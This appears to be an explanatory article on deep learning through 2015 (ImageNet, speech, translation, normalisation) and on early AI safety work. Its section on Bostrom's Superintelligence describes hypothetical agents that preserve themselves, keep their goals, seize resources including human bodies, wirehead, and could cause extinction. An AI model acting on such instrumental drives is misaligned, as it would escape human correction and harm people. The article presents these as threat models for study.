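# Deep learning in 2015: how it changed artificial intelligence and AI safety research

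## How neural networks learn, and what AI safety meant before 2015

Deep learning is a method of building computer systems that learn from examples. It uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of layers of simple units. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the function gives good answers on a large body of data. The main ideas date from the 1980s or earlier, but they became the leading approach to image and speech recognition only in the few years before the end of 2015. A turning point came in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend without causing serious harm, changed over the same period. Until then, only a few small institutes had worked on it, mostly by reasoning about hypothetical machines with explicit goals.

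### Learning from examples

Some tasks are too hard to program by writing down rules. The introduction to the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a phone that must respond when its owner speaks a wake word such as "Alexa". The microphone produces roughly 44,000 numbers a second, each the height of a sound wave at one instant, and it is very hard to write a rule that determines from those numbers whether the word was spoken. It is much easier to collect recordings and label which ones contain the word. A learning algorithm can then search for a function that reproduces the labels.

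Researchers call this supervised learning, because every training example comes with its correct answer. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without answers and the algorithm looks for structure, for instance by separating pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a numerical reward and learns which actions bring the most reward over the long run. Unlike predictions, actions change what is possible later. Putting petrol in a car, for example, achieves nothing by itself but allows trips the next day. These definitions come from Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), the notes of a grant-making project that was trying to understand the field. The three researchers said most of the recent advances were in supervised learning.

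### One layer, one loss, one step

A neural network takes in a list of numbers. A greyscale photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, for example, becomes a list of 4,096 brightness values. Each layer turns the list it receives, x, into a new list, h:

h = f(Wx + b)

W holds one weight for every connection between an input and a unit, and each unit uses its weights to compute a weighted sum of the inputs. The list b adds a constant to each sum. The layer then applies a nonlinear function f to each result. By 2015 the usual choice was the rectified linear unit, f(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, two layers would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is another weighted sum, so extra layers would not let the network compute anything that a single layer couldn't.

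The last layer produces the output y, which might be a score for each category a picture could belong to. A loss function compares y with the correct answer t and returns one number, L, that grows as the answer gets worse. Training means changing the weights to make that number small, and the rule for changing them is gradient descent:

w := w − (learning rate) × (dL/dw)

The derivative dL/dw is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Moving w in the direction opposite to the derivative's sign lowers the loss if the step is small enough.

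The smallest possible network is a single unit, here with one input x = 2, a weight w = 0.5 and a bias b fixed at 0. The correct answer is t = 3, and the loss for an output y is L = 0.5(y − t)².

- Output: y = max(0, 0.5 × 2) = 1.
- Loss: L = 0.5 × (1 − 3)² = 2.
- Gradient: dL/dw = (y − t) × (slope of f) × x = (−2) × 1 × 2 = −4.
- Step, with a learning rate of 0.1: w := 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9.

The new output is 1.8, and the loss has fallen from 2 to 0.72. A second step brings w to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.26, and further steps approach w = 1.5, where the output equals the target. A learning rate that is too high can make a step overshoot the target. At a rate of 0.5, the first step would have moved w to 2.5 and the output to 5, as far above the target as it had been below.

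In a network with more than one layer, a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers above it. Backpropagation therefore applies the chain rule of calculus from the top layer down. Suppose a second unit multiplies the first unit's output, h = 1, by a weight v = 2, without applying f. The network then gives y = 2 against a target of 3, so the error at the top is y − t = −1. The gradient for v is that error times v's input, −1 × 1 = −1. Multiplying the error by v gives the error at the lower unit, −1 × 2 = −2, and multiplying that by the slope of f and by x gives the gradient for w, −2 × 1 × 2 = −4. Each layer reuses the error already computed for the layer above, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for every weight in the network.

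There may be hundreds of millions of training examples, according to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of the field. Engineers therefore use stochastic gradient descent, in which they compute the loss on a few examples at each step rather than all of them. They average the gradients, adjust the weights and repeat with the next few examples until the average loss stops falling. Then they measure performance on a test set of examples not used in training, since a network could do well on its training data by memorising it.

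### Why most researchers had set neural networks aside

The standard way to recognise a dog in a photograph used to involve much less learning. Vision specialists wrote a feature extractor, a program that turned raw pixels into measurements they judged relevant, and fed those measurements to a simple classifier. A linear classifier, for instance, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and labels the photograph "dog" if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusted the classifier but not the feature extractor.

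A linear classifier can only divide its input space in two with a flat boundary, so accuracy depended mostly on the extractor. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same snow may be nearly identical. Good features must be sensitive to the small difference between the animals but not to the large one between the poses, and designing them took considerable skill and knowledge of the domain. A deep network learns its features instead. After training on images, its first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects.

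Researchers have wanted to train networks on raw images since the beginning of AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, which connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights. *Between the Booms*, a history of the field in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a single layer of weights can recognise only a narrow range of patterns. It cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", because no straight line separates the cases where that is true from those where it is false. Extra layers remove this limit, but training them requires a way to adjust the weights in the middle of the network. Several groups independently found such a method, backpropagation, in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought it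 to wide attention.

Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and commercial cheque-reading machines used them from 1996. But LeCun and colleagues write that the machine-learning community had "largely forsaken" neural networks in the late 1990s. They are not neutral, since much of that work was their own, but the *Communications* history also describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s.

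One reason was that many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights where no small change reduces the loss although much better settings exist elsewhere. Many also believed that no system could learn useful layers of features with little prior knowledge of the domain. Backpropagation also needed a lot of computing power and data, and researchers had good alternatives. Judea Pearl had rebuilt much of AI on probability in the 1980s, and by about 1992, according to Communications of the ACM, statistical methods trained on large bodies of text had displaced hand-written rules in language processing. Learning from data was already winning, but neural networks were not the favoured way to do it.

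The fear of local minima proved mostly groundless. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever training starts, and that the flat spots in the loss are mainly saddle points, from which some direction still leads down. The complaint about resources was fair, and it was reasonable in 2000 to judge neural networks by what they could do on the computers of the time. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman dated the core ideas to the mid-1980s and said they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Interest revived around 2006, when a group in a Canadian research programme used unsupervised learning to give deep networks sensible starting weights. This step later turned out to be necessary only for small data sets.

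### The argument of *Superintelligence*

A separate and much smaller literature covered what would happen if AI succeeded. Its most complete account was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book's argument is about what a very capable agent would do, where an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about a goal. The argument does not depend on neural networks or any other technique.

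The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, would then find further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the term "intelligence explosion" to him. Bostrom was more guarded, writing that a "fast or medium takeoff looks more likely" than a slow one but granting that the first machine to reach human level might need expensive supercomputers whose number nobody could quickly increase. If the change were fast, one system might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. One objection is that progress may be gradual. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of chess programs, which took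 decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. This is evidence against a sudden jump, but it is limited because people improved the chess programs, whereas Good's argument was about programs that improve themselves.

Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that nothing in this skill rules out a brilliant planner whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach.

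The traditional reply is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and be moved to act on it. Bostrom has several answers. On David Hume's view, beliefs alone never motivate, so learning a moral truth would not change an agent's desires. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might never form those beliefs at all. Bostrom can also agree that such an agent would be irrational, because his thesis is about intelligence in a narrow sense, and an unreasonable agent may still be powerful. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, observes that these answers depend on an assumption the book does not state explicitly, that designers could give a machine final goals that are both stable and overwhelming.

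The thesis is only about what is possible, which makes it hard to deny but also means that it gives no guidance on which goals a real system would have. Bostrom adds that a machine that values only the digits of pi would be far easier to build than one that values human welfare. In 2014 there was no advanced system on which to test this. The Stanford doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, whom GiveWell quotes, offered a reason to believe something similar. He argued that a learning system with false beliefs about the world makes wrong predictions and so receives correction from the world, but that it might never receive such correction for wrong values.

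The remaining premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable agent is likely to pursue certain things whatever its final goal, because they usually help achieve it. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. The last makes the argument alarming, because people need resources too and, as he points out, their bodies contain material an agent could use. Giving the agent a modest goal doesn't remove the danger. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them can still use more resources to check the count, and then to check the check. As long as it has nothing better to do, the small gain in certainty is worth taking.

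There are several objections to this argument, some of which Bostrom raises himself. An agent may gain too little from expansion to justify it if it lacks efficient technology for gathering resources or faces rivals of similar strength. A machine rewarded for results might also set its own reward signal to the maximum and stop pursuing anything else. Researchers call this wireheading, and GiveWell counted it among the reasons for doubt. In the book, Bostrom instead treats the wireheading machine as an example of the danger, since it too could convert its surroundings into infrastructure that serves its goal.

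A more serious doubt is whether advanced AI will consist of agents at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had argued in 2012 that tools might well come first. By tools he meant systems that answer questions or analyse data without weighing actions by their consequences and choosing the best. An image classifier of the kind described above, for example, only turns pixels into scores and has no use for resources. If powerful tools arrived before powerful agents, they might also change the conditions under which people had to deal with the agents. Bostrom's argument holds for a system that plans over a wide range of actions in the real world, and in 2014 it was unclear when anyone would build one or whether it would come from machine learning.

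If all the premises hold, the first superintelligence could easily have a goal that takes no account of people, reasons to take what they depend on, and the power to do so. Bostrom calls human extinction a possible result. The argument doesn't require the system to be malicious or to misunderstand what people want. In an online debate about Bostrom's book, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave a less philosophical version. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its stated objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the system can do what they asked and still produce a result they don't want. GiveWell reviewed the published criticism and found it largely unconvincing, partly because many critics argued against the idea of conscious or evil machines, which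 Bostrom had not predicted. It also called the argument "highly speculative" and the timing highly uncertain.

### A small field and a sceptical panel

Few people worked on AI safety before 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated mission was at first to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and later to reduce the risk from an unfriendly one. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, was founded in 2005. GiveWell reported that MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014 and that the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013. Together that is a little over $2 million a year, and part of the Oxford money went to dangers other than AI. GiveWell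 also found that very little of the attention to the problem came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. MIRI leaned towards mathematics, formal logic and philosophy.

Mainstream AI researchers had considered the question once, in some depth. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. The panel conferred by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Its organisers chose the site partly because molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA there in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun but not Hinton, LeCun or Bengio.

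The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They did not say how many members held each view. The group that examined these fears wanted AI scientists to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and to turn attention to nearer problems. The panel also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. Other groups on the panel discussed privacy, malicious software that learns, systems that can explain their reasoning, and legal liability for the decisions of autonomous machines.

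The panel was calm partly because of the field's pace, which its chairs said AI scientists themselves found "somewhat disappointing". Five years later, Selman reported that the mood had changed among a good fraction of his colleagues. Progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, mainly, he said, because machine perception had begun to work. For half a century, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed something else would supply sight and hearing. Even Stanley, the robot car of 2005, had driven "blind". Deep learning was now supplying both sight and hearing. Selman also noted that the advance had not been predicted, and that many AI researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came.

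## 2012 to 2014: neural networks take over image recognition, speech and translation

Researchers in image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation had worked largely separately, and all three fields adopted deep learning within a few years. Neural networks had overtaken the older methods in image and speech recognition by 2012, and had roughly matched them in translation by the end of 2014.

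### Images

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web, sorted into about 22,000 categories. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled the photographs. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Its usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses.

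*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network from the University of Toronto with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which fed hand-designed image features to several classifiers, had an error of 26.2%. The best result of 2011 was 25.8%, according to a table of records in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016), so the older methods had made no visible progress in a year.

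The winning error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, so it overstates what one network could do. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is probably with an average of five networks trained only on the contest's images. That average had an error of 16.4%, still almost ten points lower than the runner-up's.

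The network depended on convolution, a way of connecting units that suits images. In an ordinary layer, each unit has its own weight for every input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so a single unit would need 150,528 weights. The first layer of the Toronto network had 290,400 units, so connecting it this way would have taken about 44 billion weights. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input only from a small patch of the image, here 11 by 11 pixels, and units at different positions share the same set of weights, called a kernel. The first layer had 96 kernels of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights each, or about 35,000 weights.

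For example, a kernel with the weights −1 and 1 can slide along a row of brightness values, 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, computing a weighted sum at each position. The results are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. The output is nonzero only where dark turns to light, so this kernel detects an edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the nonzero output moves with it, and the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges again at the new position.

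Sharing weights builds in the assumption that a pattern looks the same wherever it appears in an image. The researchers who spoke to Open Philanthropy gave the example of cat fur. The assumption is mostly true of photographs, and it lets the network learn more from each one. The network applies each first-layer kernel at 3,025 positions, and all of these positions contribute to the gradient for the same 363 weights.

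The network had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. Some of the convolutional layers were followed by pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood and so makes later layers less sensitive to exact position. The final layer produced 1,000 scores, which a function called softmax turned into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Depth mattered, since removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse even though none held more than 1% of the weights.

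Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked rectified linear units first among the unusual features of their design. Earlier networks often used the function tanh, which they labelled "very bad (slow to train)" in their contest slides. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, and at an input of 3 its slope is only about 0.01. Backpropagation multiplies the error by that slope, so a unit on the flat part barely learns and passes almost no error down to the layers below. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for every positive input. On a standard set of small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh.

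A network this large could easily memorise its training set. It had 60 million weights, but the 1.2 million training labels supplied only about 12 million bits of information, since picking one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits. One of the team's two main remedies was to enlarge the training set by cutting random patches out of each photograph and adding their mirror images.

The other was dropout. Each time the network processes a training image, dropout sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with probability 0.5. A unit then can't rely on particular other units being active, so it has to be useful alongside many different sets of them. At test time all units stay active, and the program halves their outputs so that the next layer receives sums of the usual size. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially,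 fitting the training images much better than new ones.

All this took a great deal of arithmetic, so the team trained its network on two graphics processors (GPUs) for five to six days. GPUs were developed to draw images for video games, but they do many simple calculations at the same time, which suits the weighted sums in a neural network. Each GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the kernels on each, and the GPUs exchanged results only at certain layers.

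In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun around the time of their work. The reason given was that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. After the contest, most of the field switched to deep networks within a year or two. The best top-5 error fell to 11.2% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014.

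### Speech

Speech recognition changed in stages, because the standard system had separable parts. It cut a recording into frames, snippets lasting a few hundredths of a second, and a hand-designed program reduced each frame to a list of coefficients. A hidden Markov model then treated speech as a chain of hidden states, each corresponding to part of a phoneme (a basic sound, such as the "k" in "cat"). It held a probability for each move from one state to the next. A Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, gave the probability that a particular state would produce the observed coefficients. For states s and frames x, the system multiplied the two probabilities over all time steps t:

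P(s, x) = ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × p(xₜ | sₜ)

It then searched for the sequence of states, and so of words, with the highest total probability.

In speech recognition, neural networks first replaced the Gaussian mixture. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explained why the mixture suited speech poorly. A speaker produces sound by moving a small number of body parts, so the hundreds of coefficients in a stretch of speech vary together in only a few ways. The paper compares them to points near the surface of a sphere. An equation can describe the sphere with a few numbers, but a Gaussian mixture needs a great many bell curves to cover its surface. A network with several layers can learn the curved shape more efficiently. The network took in several frames at once and gave a probability for each of the thousands of states in the hidden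 Markov model, which otherwise stayed the same. Researchers used the old system to label each training frame with its state.

Researchers had tried this about twenty years earlier with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), but the gain was too small to displace the Gaussian mixture. *Deep Learning for AI*, a lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes the later progress. In 2009 two graduate students with GPUs slightly beat the best result on TIMIT, a standard test of phoneme recognition. A similar network did best on large-vocabulary speech recognition in 2010, and by 2012 Google was using a version in voice search on Android phones. Hinton and colleagues wrote their review with groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM, so by then the method had support well beyond the university where it started.

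The hidden Markov model had a limitation of its own. Each state depends directly only on the one before, so earlier sounds have little influence. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, h, from each time step to the next:

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

The weights W and U are the same at every step, much as a kernel is at every position in an image. In principle h can hold information from far back in the recording, but a plain recurrent network learns long-range connections poorly. So researchers preferred long short-term memory (LSTM), in which learned gates control what enters, stays in and leaves a memory cell.

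Training a recurrent network on speech also requires a way to use transcripts that don't mark when each sound begins. The usual method was connectionist temporal classification. At every time step, the network gives a probability to each possible symbol and to a blank. The program merges consecutive repeated symbols and then deletes blanks, so over five steps both "c, c, a, blank, t" and "c, a, a, t, t" become "cat". The loss depends on the summed probability of all the sequences that produce the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark the boundaries by hand.

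Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) used such networks without a hidden Markov model in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* and reached a phoneme error rate of 17.7% on TIMIT, the lowest they knew of. Their comparisons separate the effect of depth from that of size. Of two networks with about 3.8 million weights each, the one with a single hidden layer had an error rate of 23.0% and the one with three had 18.6%. The difference is large, though they ran each experiment only once, on a test set of 24 speakers. A recurrent network trained with the same kind of loss in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008) had an error rate of 24.6%, about level with the best systems of its day. Most of the improvement between the two papers came from adding layers rather than from a new training method.

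TIMIT is a small test, and ordinary speech recognition requires whole words. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, reported on a system from the Chinese company Baidu that turned a spectrogram, a record of how much energy each frequency carries over time, directly into letters. It had up to 11 layers and trained on 11,940 hours of English speech. With few changes the same design also learned Mandarin. One separate part survived, a language model that helped choose among candidate transcripts. The team also paid workers on Mechanical Turk to transcribe the test recordings. Shakirov's table gives the resulting word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken:

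| Test | Best system listed for 2014 | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud (WSJ) | 6.9% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Audiobooks, harder part (LibriSpeech) | 21.7% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| European accents (VoxForge) | 31.2% | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| Noisy places (CHiME) | 67.9% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The system beat the workers on clearly read text, but in noise it made almost twice as many errors as they did. Crowd workers are also easier to beat than professional transcribers. In the spring of 2015 Dario Amodei, a member of the Baidu team, had given Open Philanthropy similar error rates for the state of the art, about 6–7% in clean conditions and 30% in noisy ones. He thought that these rates frustrated users and that a fourfold reduction might make speech recognition much more widely used.

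### Translation

The leading translation systems of 2014 were statistical. They divided a sentence into phrases, found likely translations of each phrase in existing bilingual texts, and used several separately tuned components to choose and order them. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced the whole arrangement with two LSTM networks. The encoder takes in the English sentence one word at a time, and its final state, a list v of 8,000 numbers, represents the sentence. The decoder starts from v and gives a probability to every word in a French vocabulary. The program selects a word, feeds it back into the decoder and repeats until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence marker. The probability of a complete translation y is a product of next-word probabilities:

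P(y | x) = ∏ P(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights of both networks to raise this probability for the correct translations. Sutskever and colleagues trained a system with 384 million weights on 12 million sentence pairs, using eight GPUs for about ten days. The system did much better when it received the English words in reverse order. This order puts the first English word just before the first French word, and gradient descent can connect the two more easily when there are fewer steps between them.

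The reversal eased a problem that came from the design itself. The encoder must pack a sentence of any length into the same quantity of numbers. In a smaller network of this type, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, found that quality dropped sharply as sentences got longer. Their solution, the attention mechanism, keeps a separate list of numbers hⱼ for every source word. Two recurrent networks produce these lists, one running forwards through the sentence and one backwards, so each list reflects the words on both sides. Before the decoder produces its i-th word, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each hⱼ and gives a score eᵢⱼ. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the decoder receives the weighted sum:

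αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Take the sentence "the man slept", with invented scores for the first two words of the French translation, "l'" and "homme":

| Source word | Score for "l'" | Weight | Score for "homme" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.02 |
| man | 1 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.96 |
| slept | −2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

For "l'" the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which add up to 10.24, and 7.39 / 10.24 = 0.72. If the three source words had the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the decoder would receive 0.72 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 1) = (0.73, 0.28). Most of that comes from "the" and much of the rest from "man". The translation depends on both words, because "the" can become "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depending on the noun that follows. Bahdanau and colleagues found this pattern in a real translation of "the man". For "European Economic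 Area", they found that the largest weights fell on the English words in reverse order, matching the French "zone économique européenne".

The scoring network needs no labels showing which words correspond. Backpropagation can train it together with the rest of the model, because a small change in a score produces a small change in the output.

Both teams tested their systems on the same English-to-French news sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

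| System | BLEU, all sentences |
|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues, without attention | 17.8 |
| Same, with attention | 26.8 |
| Same, with attention and longer training | 28.5 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, one network | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, average of five networks | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based baseline, candidates re-ranked by five networks | 36.5 |
| Best system in the 2014 competition | 37.0 |

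Attention added nine points in a like-for-like comparison, but no single network matched the phrase-based baseline, and an average of five still fell short of the best existing system. This was partly because the networks had a fixed vocabulary of common words and put a placeholder wherever a rare one belonged. In one published sample, a placeholder replaced the surname of the Audi board member Ulrich Hackenberg. On sentences without unknown words, the best attention network scored 36.2 against 35.6 for the baseline. That comparison excludes the sentences that were hardest for the networks, but the baseline also used an extra 418 million words of text.

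High BLEU scores are also a doubtful measure of translation quality. Shakirov cites a later network that scored 40.1 on a Chinese-to-English test where a human translation scored 35.8, and he took the rapid gains as a sign that learning foreign languages was becoming less useful. But the researchers had trained that network directly to maximise evaluation scores of this kind, which raised its score from 33.2. Its score above the human one is better evidence that BLEU is a weak measure than that the network translated better than a person.

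### Old methods and new resources

Many of the techniques in these systems were decades old. Besides backpropagation, they used convolution, which LeCun was using in a digit-reading network by 1990. LSTM and bidirectional recurrent networks both date from 1997. Other researchers published an early attempt at translation with neural networks the same year. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2012 ImageNet winner as basically the kind of network LeCun had been developing for years, with a few novelties.

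Labelled data on this scale was new. Before Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators introduced ImageNet in 2009, image collections had typically held tens of thousands of labelled pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues later called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". GPUs then made it practical to use so much data. Training one version of Deep Speech 2 would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU, but took three to five days on up to sixteen. The team could therefore try many more designs, which was a large advantage because the field had little theory for predicting which would work.

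The contribution of the new techniques is harder to judge. Dropout was clearly necessary for a network as large as the 2012 winner, and attention made a large difference in translation. Other refinements mattered less. In the ImageNet network, rescaling the outputs of neighbouring units reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 points and a change to the pooling reduced it by 0.3, while a single network beat the runner-up by 8 points. Using unsupervised training to set the starting weights, which had revived interest in deep networks around 2006, was already becoming unnecessary. Hinton and colleagues still recommended it for speech in 2012, but that year Hinton's own ImageNet team started from random weights and won, helped by rectified units.

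Krizhevsky and colleagues did not report how their network performed with fewer images, so their paper doesn't show how much of the gain came from data. Like Selman, they later blamed the disappointments of the 1980s on a lack of data and computing power, and the modest results of the early speech networks fit that view. Sutskever and colleagues went further, arguing that if a large network can solve a task with some setting of its weights, backpropagation will find such a setting given enough labelled examples. They thought such a setting probably exists for tasks that people can do very quickly. They offered no proof, and their claim doesn't cover tasks with few labelled examples. But it gave researchers the simple plan of collecting more examples and training a larger network. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already predicted in their 2012 ImageNet paper that their results would improve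 "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

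## 2015: very deep image networks and the comparison with human accuracy

The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had eight layers of weights. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reported better results with 16 to 19. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research trained a network with 152 layers and won that year's contest with a top-5 error of 3.6%. This looked superhuman next to the usual figure for human error on the same task, 5.1%, which came from one trained person.

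### Keeping signals at a usable size

Each layer changes the size of the numbers that pass through it, and in a deep network these changes multiply. If every layer halves the numbers, 30 layers shrink them about a billionfold, and if every layer doubles them, they grow by the same factor. The errors that backpropagation sends down through the layers can shrink or grow in the same way. The lower layers stop learning if the errors vanish, and training breaks down if they explode.

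Well-chosen starting weights reduce the problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, calculated that a layer of rectified units multiplies the variance of its signals by ½ × n × Var(w), where n is the number of inputs to each unit and Var(w) is the variance of the random starting weights. The ½ appears because a rectified unit sets negative values, about half of the total, to zero. Signals keep their size when the product equals 1, so the weights should have a standard deviation of √(2/n). For a unit that receives 512 numbers from each position in a 3-by-3 patch, n is 4,608 and the standard deviation is about 0.021. A 30-layer network trained successfully with such weights but made no progress under an older rule that ignored the effect of the rectifier.

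Weights change during training, though, so the signals can drift again. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, described a method they had developed at Google for correcting the signals at every training step:

1. The program collects the weighted sums that one unit computes for all the images in the current batch. With four images, these might be 1, 7, 9 and 15.
2. It computes their mean, μ = 8, and their variance, σ² = 25.
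3. It subtracts the mean from each sum and divides by the standard deviation, 5. The results are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.
4. It multiplies each result by a number γ, adds a number β, and applies the nonlinear function. Gradient descent adjusts γ and β along with the weights.

In symbols, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The last step lets the network undo the normalisation where that helps. With γ = 5 and β = 8, the values in the example return to 1, 7, 9 and 15.

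Backpropagation must account for the mean and variance. Suppose the gradient leaves them out, and a training step raises a unit's constant b by 1 to reduce the loss. The mean also rises by 1, so the subtraction cancels the change and the loss stays the same. The next step raises b again, and b grows without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy saw networks diverge in early experiments when they computed the normalisation outside the gradient step. After training, fixed averages replace the batch averages, so the output for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

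Batch normalisation allowed much higher learning rates, and with it a leading image network reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speed-up to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", their name for the changes in a layer's inputs as the layers below it learn. The measured speed-up doesn't establish that this explanation is correct. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out that the method cannot work on a batch of one example, because subtracting the mean would leave only zeros.

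### Why deeper networks got worse

These methods made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers, but beyond some depth the results got worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, compared networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, with and without a change to the design that they called a residual connection. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of validation images for which the network's single best guess was wrong:

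| Layers | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |

Overfitting cannot explain the plain networks' results, because the 34-layer one had a higher error on the training images too, throughout training.

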